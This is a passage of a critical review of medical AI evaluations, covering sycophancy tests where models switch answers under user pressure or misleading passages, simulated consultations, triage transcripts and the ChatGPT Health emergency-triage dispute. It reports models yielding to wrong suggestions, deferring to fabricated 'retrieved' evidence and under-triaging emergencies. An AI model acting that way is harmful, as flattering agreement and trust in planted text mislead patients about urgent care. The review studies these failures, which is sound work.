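| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6% | 42.6% | 35.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 61.8% | 6.0% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 58.2% | 5.9% | 49.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 36.3% | 65.7% |

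Three Qwen 3 models account for more than half of the average fall, and their scores are close to what coin flips would produce. A coin flip at each turn would leave 6.25% of the questions after four turns and 12.5% after three. These models scored 5.9 to 6.0% on MedQA and 12.8 to 13.5% on the other two sets. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a severe failure to resist suggestions, but a fault in the script or in the program that read the models' answers seems likelier to me than sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). A sycophantic model would switch nearly every time, not half the time. To end at 6%, the models must also have guessed at the first turn, before there was any suggestion to resist, yet they did much better than that on ordinary questions with more options.

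Without those three models, the mean drop on MedQA is about 7.6 points. Some of that drop may be random, because the models ran at a setting that lets their answers vary, and the sequence gave them four chances to make an error instead of one. GPT-5.2, the newest of the 17, lost 0.8 points on MedQA, 2.3 on the JAMA cases and 2.5 on MedMCQA, which on 400 questions could be chance.

### Defending "None of the above"

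In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer and made "None of the above" the correct choice, so the model had to reject one distractor after another. They report that abstention fell by 32.4 points on MedQA, twice the fall in accuracy, and conclude that models switch away from an abstention more readily than from an answer.

That comparison uses the wrong baseline. The appendix compares the final abstention rates with the models' accuracy when the right answer was present, using figures repeated from the first experiment. It should compare them with how often the models chose "None of the above" when they saw all the distractors at once, which *CLEAR* also reports. The table compares the two baselines on the JAMA cases, which had three distractors both times.

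| Model | Baseline used: accuracy | Proper baseline: abstention, all at once | Abstention, one distractor per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5% | 26.0% | 19.8% |

Spreading the wrong answers over several turns makes models only somewhat worse at rejecting them. Against the proper baseline, the average fall is about 6 points instead of 32.7, which is smaller than the 13.5-point fall in accuracy on the same cases. GPT-5.2 loses less than 2 points instead of 29.5.

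The two-turn test measures whether a model can also switch answers for a good reason. After the model rejects one distractor, the next message suggests either the right answer or another distractor. Guo and colleagues write that many models switch "blindly", accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. This holds for the three suspicious Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models, but on average the models accepted 65.7% of right suggestions and 36.3% of wrong ones on MedQA.

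Most models can therefore tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they accept too many bad ones, especially on hard cases. On the JAMA cases, GPT-4o switched to the right answer 94.4% of the time and to a wrong one 53.0% of the time. GPT-5.2's rates were 92.9% and 20.1% there, and 88.8% and 21.4% on MedMCQA. (The running text gives about 20% as its wrong-switch rate on MedQA, but the appendix gives 4.2%.)

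The script may encourage some of these switches. "None of the above" literally refers to the options already listed, so a model could stand by its rejection of the first distractor and still consider the new one. People who suggest an alternative also usually have a reason for it, but here the suggestion was chosen at random.

### When someone disputes the answer

Patients and colleagues often give reasons for the answer they favour. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. The models first answered normally, with step-by-step reasoning, and then received one further message. Some messages only asked the model to check its work. Others said that someone favoured a wrong answer, or included a passage of 4 to 10 sentences, written by GPT-4.1, that made the most plausible wrong option look better.

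The requests to check are the control because they add a second turn without misleading content. The table gives accuracy after each kind of message.

| Second message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 84.7% | 64.2% |
| Briefly review your reasoning | 91.3% | 92.5% | 90.8% | 84.1% | 64.4% |
| Remove any assumptions | 69.6% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 84.9% | 63.2% |
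| Colleagues chose a wrong letter | 69.0% | 93.0% | 91.5% | 83.2% | 63.6% |
| A senior clinician favours a wrong letter | 54.0% | 92.0% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 32.9% |
| An answer checker expects a wrong letter | 31.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 40.1% | 58.0% |
| Misleading passage, offered as context | 29.9% | 49.0% | 35.9% | 37.2% | 20.7% |
| Misleading passage, offered as something found | 13.5% | 47.8% | 32.5% | 27.6% | 24.4% |

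Asking again barely lowered the scores of four of the five models, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost over 20 points when told to remove its assumptions, although nobody had suggested another answer. Part of this drop depended on the opening instructions, which warned the model about doctors' blind spots. Without them, it scored 83.1% after the same message. Deference can't explain all of its losses under misleading messages, since its answers were already unstable when someone only questioned its reasoning.

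GPT-4.1 shows a different weakness. A senior clinician's opinion lowered its accuracy by half a point, but a misleading passage lowered it by more than 40. The two kinds of passage came from the same generator and differed only in how the message introduced them. For GPT-4.1, the introduction made a difference of about one point, so the medical argument evidently changed its answers regardless of the apparent source. For Claude Sonnet 4, presenting the passage as found information lowered accuracy by a further 16 points.

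Manczak and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write factual passages, but in one published example it wrote that doxorubicin, a cancer drug, damages hearing. The question concerns a man who lost his hearing during treatment for bladder cancer, and the drug known for that side effect is cisplatin. GPT-4.1 identified the mismatch when the passage was one sentence long, but followed the passage when it was twenty sentences long.

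Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading text in the first message far better than in a later one. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the first-message tests used different sentences and never included the long passages. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, single false sentences overturned about half of newer models' correct answers without a second turn. Isolating the effect of the conversation would require comparing the same passage placed before the model's first answer and after it.

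A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did somewhat better. Manczak and colleagues report that it fell from 93.9% to 25.5% when the misleading passage appeared as retrieved evidence. They published this figure on the website of Dynamo AI, where most of the team worked. It comes from a later version of the study, with more than 15 models and a filtered set of 1,050 questions, and is not in the October 2025 preprint, which tested Claude Sonnet 4. The passages were again synthetic, so the result does not measure how often a real search system would supply such text.

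Claude models also did comparatively badly in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026), in which a user disagreed with ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and pressed them increasingly hard. Gemini models resisted most, followed by OpenAI models and then Claude models. Some of the questions asked for an open-ended diagnosis, so models can yield even when they aren't choosing between lettered options.

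### A patient who has to be asked

In all these tests, the model starts with a complete case that an examiner has already organized, whereas a doctor normally has to ask for the facts. CRAFT-MD, a framework from 2025, simulated this questioning by having one model play the patient while the tested model asked the questions. Models diagnosed less accurately from these conversations than from the written case, even when given four options. Using simulated patients also saves time on large tests, since CRAFT-MD can process 10,000 conversations in two or three days with about 16 hours of expert checking, while the same work would take people an estimated 1,150 hours.

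*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 1,387 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o sorted each case into a record with 24 fields, such as when the symptoms began and what medicines the patient takes, and resident physicians corrected the records. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, played the patient and answered only from the record. The tested model received a short note of examination findings, asked questions for up to 20 turns, and then gave a one-line diagnosis.

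The same models also diagnosed the same cases from the full record, again without options. This comparison is much fairer than one with exam scores, because removing the options alone had lowered models' scores by 10 to 26 points.

| Model | Accuracy, full record | Accuracy, consultation | Fall in points | Share of recorded facts elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 | 14.0% |
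| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 39.1 | 25.7% |
| GLM-5 | 64.7% | 31.2% | 33.5 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT (medical) | 60.6% | 35.9% | 24.8 | 37.2% |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 | 24.0% |

All 15 models lost between 13 and 39 points of accuracy. They elicited at most 37% of the recorded facts, so missing information is a likely cause, but choosing good questions can matter more than asking many. Kimi K2.5 had the highest accuracy after eliciting only 14% of the facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 elicited 30% and did much worse. Allowing more turns made the questions more relevant, but accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

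Mohamed and colleagues also classified 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model did not ask the questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had enough information to decide but hedged or recommended further tests, and in 13% it named only a broad syndrome. Another 9% ended without a usable diagnosis.

Whether hedging is a failure depends on the purpose. If a model tells the man with the sore calf that he might have a clot or a burst cyst and needs a scan today, it has given him good advice. *MedRoundsQA* would probably mark that answer wrong because it doesn't give a single diagnosis. The test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, at least when the next step matters more than the name of the disease.

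The simulated patient may also lower models' scores. Exam cases leave out most of a person's history, and the simulated patient has to say it isn't sure about anything missing from the record. A sensible question about an earlier blood clot could therefore get a useless reply, although a real patient would normally know. The way the patient talks also affects accuracy, which was 7 to 8 points lower for the least educated simulated patients than for the most educated, even when the medical facts were the same.

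Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 difficult cases, which gives some idea of how much the set-up contributes to wrong diagnoses. They diagnosed 48% correctly in about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 19 cases right, and the lowest-scoring physician got 27. The models did worse than the physicians under the same conditions, but the physicians also missed about half the cases. Without the physicians' scores on the full records, we cannot tell how much the artificial consultation lowered their accuracy.

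### Facts that arrive without a question

A model's reasoning is easier to separate from its skill at asking questions if it doesn't have to ask any. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models transcripts of conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Language models wrote 425 of the transcripts from hospital records, and emergency doctors wrote another 50. The six models assigned one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, and again at four later points as they saw more of the transcript.

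Each request contained only the instructions and the transcript so far, with no earlier answer from the model. Nobody pushed the model towards a different answer, so giving in to pressure can't explain a poor result. A failure to ask questions can't explain it either, because the nurse asked them.

Srirag and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the true urgency levels on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors count more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the complete hospital record, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. They scored lower with the transcripts at every point, and reading the whole conversation didn't significantly improve their scores over reading only the first four turns. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning didn't remove this plateau.

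Those first four turns contain the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. Deleting them lowered agreement at every point, by up to 0.21 after four turns, while deleting later passages had almost no effect. Srirag and colleagues call this *anchoring*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial piece of information. But when they moved the complaint to the end of the transcript, agreement returned to its usual level once the models reached the complaint. The models thus seem to give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears, which is slightly different from relying too heavily on whatever comes first.

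Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did identify other important details, finding more warning signs in the later turns of urgent cases than in those of minor ones. But the four open models assigned less probability to the correct level as the dialogue went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

In another test, the models could choose when to commit to an answer. Most did so within the first half of the conversation, while three emergency clinicians tended to wait. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22. The clinicians' results show that the transcripts contained enough information, so Srirag and colleagues have good evidence that the models failed to use it.

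All six models under-triaged the most urgent patients at every point and over-triaged many minor cases, rating them level 2 or 3. The test had about equal numbers of patients at each level, whereas real emergency departments see many more at the middle levels. The models' average scores might therefore be higher there, even if they still under-triaged the most urgent patients.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

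Researchers scripted all these conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used real ones from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer questions. They took 238 threads with at least two follow-up questions each and had five models answer every question in turn. GPT-4o scored each answer 0, 50 or 100 by comparing it with the physician's.

| Model | First question | Second question | Third question | Third question, with physicians' earlier answers |
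|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

A model might do worse later in a thread because it builds on its own earlier mistakes. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced the model's earlier answers with the physicians' real ones. Scores (last column) rose clearly only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell for three of the other models. The replacement also removed a mismatch in the main test, where patients replied to advice the model had never given.

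Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder to answer, but they may also be harder to mark. The judge scored answers on whether they gave the same explanation, next steps and warnings as one physician's short reply, and a follow-up reply often depends on what that physician has already said. Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of other physicians, and no second physician answered the same questions. The fall in scores is therefore good evidence that the models' answers differed more from the original physician's, but weaker evidence that they became worse.

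Models answered incorrectly 35 to 44% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 6 to 22% after a fully correct one. Earlier errors may have led to later ones, but differences in difficulty between threads would produce the same pattern, because a thread with one hard question is likely to contain others.

Evidence from real threads also suggests that the exam-style results may not fully carry over. Stanwyck and colleagues, cited by Munnangi and Savage, report that exam-style tests overestimate how strongly an earlier chat biases a model.

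### How much is yielding, and how much is missing facts

Three of these tests included GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. When it was offered wrong alternatives one at a time, its accuracy fell by 5.5 points on MedQA and 16.8 on the JAMA cases. It had all the facts, so this drop comes mostly from yielding to the suggestions, with some randomness. By the third question of a real thread, its accuracy had fallen by 8.0 points, although nobody had pressed it to change its answer. When it had to conduct the consultation itself, its accuracy fell by 35.9 points.

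Missing facts explain at most about half of that largest loss of 36 points. GPT-4o failed 68% of the consultations in *MedRoundsQA*, and reviewers found that it had not asked decisive questions in 28% of the failures they examined, which would correspond to about 19% of all consultations. Even if GPT-4o would have diagnosed all of these correctly from the full record, about 17 points of the loss would remain. Reviewers also found hedging in 35% of its failures, but it is unknown how much of this is poor judgment and how much comes from the requirement to give a single diagnosis.

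Researchers could narrow this down by giving GPT-4o transcripts of consultations in which a resident physician reached the right diagnosis, and asking it for a diagnosis and the next step. If it named the disease, its main weakness would be in asking questions. If it failed to name the disease but recommended the right next step, the problem would be largely in the scoring. The triage results suggest that it would sometimes get both wrong, even when given all the facts.

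## The dispute over emergency triage by ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing whether it sends people with medical emergencies to hospital. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI objected that the test did not resemble real use. A second team then gave the same cases to other models in four formats, and the share of emergencies scored as under-triaged ranged from 17% to 50%.

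### Sixty vignettes and four letters

The Mount Sinai researchers wrote two vignettes for each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history, and one that added measurements such as blood tests, heart rate and examination findings. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, covering every combination of the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as having no insurance. This produced 960 answers, each in a new conversation.

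Every message ended with the same answer scaffold. ChatGPT Health had to give an explanation of at most 150 words, a confidence between 0 and 100%, and exactly one of these letters:

- A: staying at home and keeping an eye on the problem is enough
- B: a doctor's appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency department, immediately

The message also told it to use only the information provided, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

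Three physicians on the team set the gold labels from published guidelines. They gave half the vignettes a single letter and the other half two neighbouring letters, either of which counted as right. One of the scenarios with two right answers resembles the calf case: a calf swells after a long journey, and both C and D are acceptable. The man with the sore calf needs to see a doctor today, but the scale has no letter between C, which is later, and D, which is more drastic.

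### Thirty-three answers about two illnesses

Only two of the 30 scenarios had D as their single right answer. One was an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. Each scenario had two versions with 16 variants each, for a total of 64 answers. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them, which gives the 51.6% figure.

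A peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, so the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended going to the emergency department for all of them.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
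| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17.2%. Ramaswamy and colleagues had a reason to keep the two sets apart, because they ran the textbook cases on January 27, possibly on a different version of the product. But neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the result depends mostly on how much of the test is about asthma. The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and its error rate is 88%, compared with 3% for the other five scenarios together.

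The 16 variants don't help much with this. The same reviewer pointed out that changing race, gender and other details had barely affected the answers, so the product had not really undergone 960 different tests. The main result for emergencies comes from repeated descriptions of two patients.

Some of the errors are still hard to excuse, because ChatGPT Health did not need to ask for more information. All five DKA errors came in the version with laboratory results, which met the diagnostic criteria for the condition. In the examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, the model identified probable DKA in its explanation, noted that the patient was alert and could sip fluids, and chose C. It made no DKA errors when given only the symptoms. The team suggests that normal values among the results may lead the model to underestimate the urgency, but across both illnesses the difference between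 the two versions (56.2% under-triage with measurements, 46.9% without) could easily be due to chance.

### Mild cases and reassuring remarks

ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of answers when the gold label was A. The rate was 34.4% when the vignette included measurements and 95.3% when it did not. Accuracy was much higher in the middle of the scale, at 93.0% for B and 76.9% for C.

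For patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours (option C), 21.9% of ChatGPT Health's answers recommended more urgent care than necessary. The only more urgent option was the emergency department (D), so Healthcare Brew's (2026) report that the product sent nobody there without an emergency can be true only of the mildest cases.

Some of the over-triage of mild cases may not be a mistake. In one scenario, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding. The gold label was A, monitoring at home, but 31 of 32 answers recommended more than that. Many doctors would probably give the same advice to a stranger they couldn't examine.

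The scoring favors a model that tends to choose the middle of the scale. C counts as right for 38 of the 60 vignettes, so a program that always answered C would score 63% while missing every clear emergency. ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy works out to about 81%.

Remarks that played down the symptoms made ChatGPT Health's answers to borderline cases less stable, but there is no sign that they made it miss emergencies. On the vignettes with two acceptable answers, it departed from its usual answer 3.3% of the time without such a remark and 13.3% of the time with one. The study's abstract says that most of these shifts were toward less urgent care, but the count was only 21 of 40, and nearly all answers stayed within the acceptable range. On the urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4% against 17.9%), a difference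 that could be due to chance.

Adding normal laboratory results had a more alarming effect on the banner that ChatGPT Health can show to direct people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. In another scenario, it appeared more often with results. Across seven scenarios with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, and it did not appear more often for patients at greater risk. The objection that the model was forced to answer with a letter is weaker here because the banner is separate from the letter, although nobody has tested whether the scaffold influences the banner.

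The confidence figure that the scaffold required did not help identify wrong answers. ChatGPT Health averaged 79.3% confidence when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and this small gap disappeared when the team compared answers to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also used letters from A to D, found high stated confidence in all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency. This is unsurprising because the chatbots stated high confidence 95.6% of the time.

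### The objections and the defence

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions and add context, whereas the test took a single recommendation from a single message.

The company also said that only a limited number of people had access. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that about 40 million people a day were using the tool. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, gives that number for ChatGPT as a whole, which is far more plausible because ChatGPT Health was only a few weeks old.

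Peer reviewers had raised similar problems before publication. One wrote that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers type. Another asked whether the team had tried other prompts, and suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used one template and tested no alternatives. They did not run the free-text version, but they added the requirement to answer with a letter to the study's limitations and presented the work as a stress test.

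They had several reasons for keeping the format. A fixed message let them isolate the effects of race, gender and the other factors, which would be difficult if every patient wrote differently. No judge has to interpret an answer given as a letter. OpenAI's set of health tests, HealthBench, covers referral to emergency care, so the company evidently considers this part of what its product should do, and people will ask about emergencies whatever the disclaimers say. These are good reasons to run the test, but they don't show that its error rate applies to ordinary conversations.

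Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rate is probably a lower bound for ordinary use, because their vignettes were complete and well organised. They say performance with the incomplete messages of real consumers "is unlikely to be superior". Missing facts can do harm, as the simulated consultations in the previous section showed. But in a real conversation the model can ask for those facts, and in the team's own data ChatGPT Health handled DKA better when the message left out the laboratory results.

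Their strongest point concerns the asthma case and doesn't depend on the percentage. Mount Sinai quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the system identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A patient who receives a calm explanation and the letter C may well wait until the next day. Nadkarni, the senior author, told Riddle that the product got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when there was an "element of time".

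### An asthma case that depended on the letter

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much of the error came from the format. The results below come from the October 2026 version of the paper, which differs in important ways from the first.

In the first study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. The five models averaged 63.6% with a scaffold like the one from Mount Sinai and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free-text answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about 15 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve.

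One asthma case produced a much larger difference. When forced to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. The two Claude models did so every time in both formats. The team also tested the scaffold's other restrictions one by one, including the word limit and the ban on questions. These made little difference to two models that had trouble, so the forced letter seemed to be responsible.

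But requiring the models to answer with a letter caused this failure only with some wordings of the case. Given a shorter patient message without measurements, all five models chose emergency care in every run, with or without that requirement.

The first study also compared GPT-5.2 directly with ChatGPT Health. Given the exact Mount Sinai prompt, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants of the original symptoms-only asthma vignette. ChatGPT Health had chosen it once. Both received the same prompt, so the prompt can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors on this vignette. The Mount Sinai team's log lists a reasoning version of GPT-5-mini as the model behind the product at the time, and a weaker model may partly explain the errors.

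Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.2 on this check, apparently because of the remarks from family or friends. On the symptoms-only asthma and DKA vignettes, it chose the emergency department in 13 of 16 answers without such a remark and in 3 of 16 with one. This is a large effect on clear emergencies, and the Mount Sinai team did not find one like it in ChatGPT Health.

### The original vignettes in four formats

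The first study changed several things at once, because the ordinary messages lacked both the scaffold and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). For the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the 60 original vignettes, each in its basic variant, and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. They tested six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, two Claude models and two Gemini models.

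The team rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might type, keeping the facts the same. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight. Two language models then judged the free-text answers.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four asthma and DKA vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
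| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free-text answers did worse this time. Patient wording did not worsen results when the model had to answer with a letter, and free-text answers lowered overall accuracy only slightly when the original wording was kept. Accuracy was lowest and under-triage most frequent when patient wording was combined with free-text answers, the condition closest to ordinary use.

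The emergency rate differs threefold between the best and worst formats, but overall accuracy differs by less than six points because only 4 of the 60 vignettes require answer D. With the patient's wording, switching from a letter to free text raised under-triage on those four vignettes by 29 points, which accounts for only about 2 of the 5.7 points lost overall.

The direction of the free-text errors also varied with what the vignette contained. The judges recorded 76 cases of over-triage and 34 of under-triage when it included measurements, compared with 94 of over-triage and 103 of under-triage when it gave only symptoms.

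Fraile Navarro and colleagues originally blamed triage failure on the evaluation format, "not model capability", in the title of their paper, and argued that natural interaction "rescues" triage. After running an experiment that contradicted this claim, they now write that it does not hold in general, and the new title says "not only model capability".

They also put a long instruction before the patient's message, telling the model to think like a frontline clinician and to judge a condition's urgency separately from its seriousness. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest score in the paper. The result is at most a promising hint, because it comes from a single run on 60 cases, where three answers change the score by 5 points. An early version of the scoring program misread formatted answers and recorded over-triage that had not occurred.

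### "Be seen today"

The vignettes used to calculate the emergency rates show why free text scored so badly. The table shows how many answers out of 12 counted as under-triage.

| Vignette | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, letter | Patient's wording, free text: first judge, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with laboratory results | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 9, 6 |
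| Asthma, with measurements | 0 | 0 | 5, 4 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 8 | 10 | 12, 12 |

The DKA patient without laboratory results is the clearest case. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the models' free-text answers all gave similar advice. The symptoms looked like DKA, so the patient should check glucose and ketones (acids that a home test can measure) immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking wasn't possible. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, and they often scored the recommendation to be seen that day as C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

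Converting the advice to a letter loses two details. "Today" becomes "within 24–48 hours", because the scale has no option between that and the emergency department. The letter also omits the condition that determines whether the patient goes to hospital. Patients with DKA who follow the advice will normally find high ketones and go, and so will those who have no test strips. Some people who only feel ill will avoid the trip. The test still records the advice as a missed emergency.

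That reading is charitable, because the advice works only if the patient reads to the end, has working test strips and acts on the result immediately. A frightened 23-year-old who stops reading at "be seen today" and books a late appointment could get much sicker while waiting. Scoring the answer as C is therefore strict but not absurd.

The two judges often disagreed about whether an answer sent the patient to the emergency department. When the models responded to the original DKA symptoms in free text, the first judge counted one of six answers as doing so, and the second counted five of the same six. Across the four emergency vignettes in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to the first judge and 25% according to the second. The published rate of 35.4% is the average of the two.

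Conditional advice was common well beyond the emergencies. A keyword search found it in 60% of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. The original scaffold rules out such a question as an answer. The free-text test allows it but never supplies the patient's reply, so it scores the opening of a conversation as if it were the end. (Measurements inside smaller open models on the same vignettes, which the next section covers, also locate the effect of the format near the point where the model answers.)

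The conditional answer does not explain every error in the original study. In one of the DKA errors, ChatGPT Health also answered conditionally, advising the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. But that patient already had blood results showing DKA, so there was nothing left to check before going to hospital.

### Was the asthma attack an emergency?

Models, including ChatGPT Health, mostly answered C for the symptoms-only asthma patient in every format, so the format can't be the main reason they chose it. Either the models or the gold label may have been wrong.

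The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. The patient has used the inhaler four times, with partial relief, and can still speak in full sentences. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the models typically advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The clinician who audited a sample of the answers did not think D was required.

The version with measurements is harder to dismiss. It adds low oxygen, reduced airflow and a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. A person struggling for air normally breathes fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the breathing muscles are tiring. Ramaswamy and colleagues read the combination as impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health answered C to this version 13 times out of 16, while the six other models, with the same scaffold, gave the labelled answer,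 D, all 12 times.

The headline figure depends heavily on which answers are labeled correct. If C also counted as correct for the symptoms-only asthma patient, ChatGPT Health's under-triage would fall from 33 of 64 answers to 18, or 28%. If C counted for both versions of the patient, 5 errors would remain, or 8%. The format would still affect the other six models. With C accepted for the symptoms-only patient, they would show no under-triage in either letter format but 25% in free text with the patient's wording.

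Part of the problem is that the researchers wrote each scenario with and without measurements but gave both versions the same gold label, even when the measurements made the case an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that the omissions are sometimes unrealistic, since a person with known type 1 diabetes would usually have a glucose reading available. The psychiatric triage test avoided this problem by requiring each message to contain every fact needed for its label.

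It is not obvious which doctors are right. The three Mount Sinai physicians agreed closely, with a score of 0.90 where 1 is perfect agreement. But one of them had compiled the guidelines that all three used, so the score partly measures how consistently they read the same documents. The opposing evidence comes from one clinician's audit of 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. The clinician rated 20 of 23 as safe. In a second look at 15 contested answers, the clinician's own choice of urgency fell within the gold label less than half the time. This evidence shows that the labels are disputable but is far too limited to replace them. Emergency physicians from outside both teams would be better placed to settle the dispute.

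### A different product and separate answers

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accessed their models through an API, without any instructions and safeguards OpenAI adds to the health product. Their results therefore can't show whether ChatGPT Health would have sent more or fewer patients to hospital if it had been free to answer in its own words.

The second study also used only the basic variant of each vignette. On those same four emergency messages, ChatGPT Health had chosen a letter below D once, so the models' 16.7% should be compared with 25% rather than 51.6%. Four answers from ChatGPT Health are too few to distinguish the two rates. The paper lists this among its limitations, but its discussion still treats the 16.7% as evidence that the original figure failed to reproduce.

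A deeper problem is that the models produced a new answer in each format. When a model writes "be seen today" in one run and "D" in another, the judge may have mistranslated the first answer, or the model may really have recommended less urgent care when it wrote freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe the advice as "identical" in the two formats in their discussion, but they contradict this in their limitations section, where they rightly say that the design can't separate a change in advice from a change in scoring.

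The original prompt asks for a written explanation beside the letter, which offers a way to look into this. Researchers could hide the letters, have the same judges read the explanations, and count how often the judges chose C when the model had chosen D. If this happened often, much of the free-text penalty would come from the judging. The explanations are short and may leave out the recommendation, so a firmer test would be to give each free-text answer back to the model that wrote it and ask it to choose the matching letter.

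The letter formats were not quite equivalent either. The original scaffold asks for an explanation and a confidence figure, while the patient-style version allows only the letter. Like the original study, the replication bases its emergency rates on two illnesses, with two runs per model in most formats. The statistical tests treat answers to related vignettes as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

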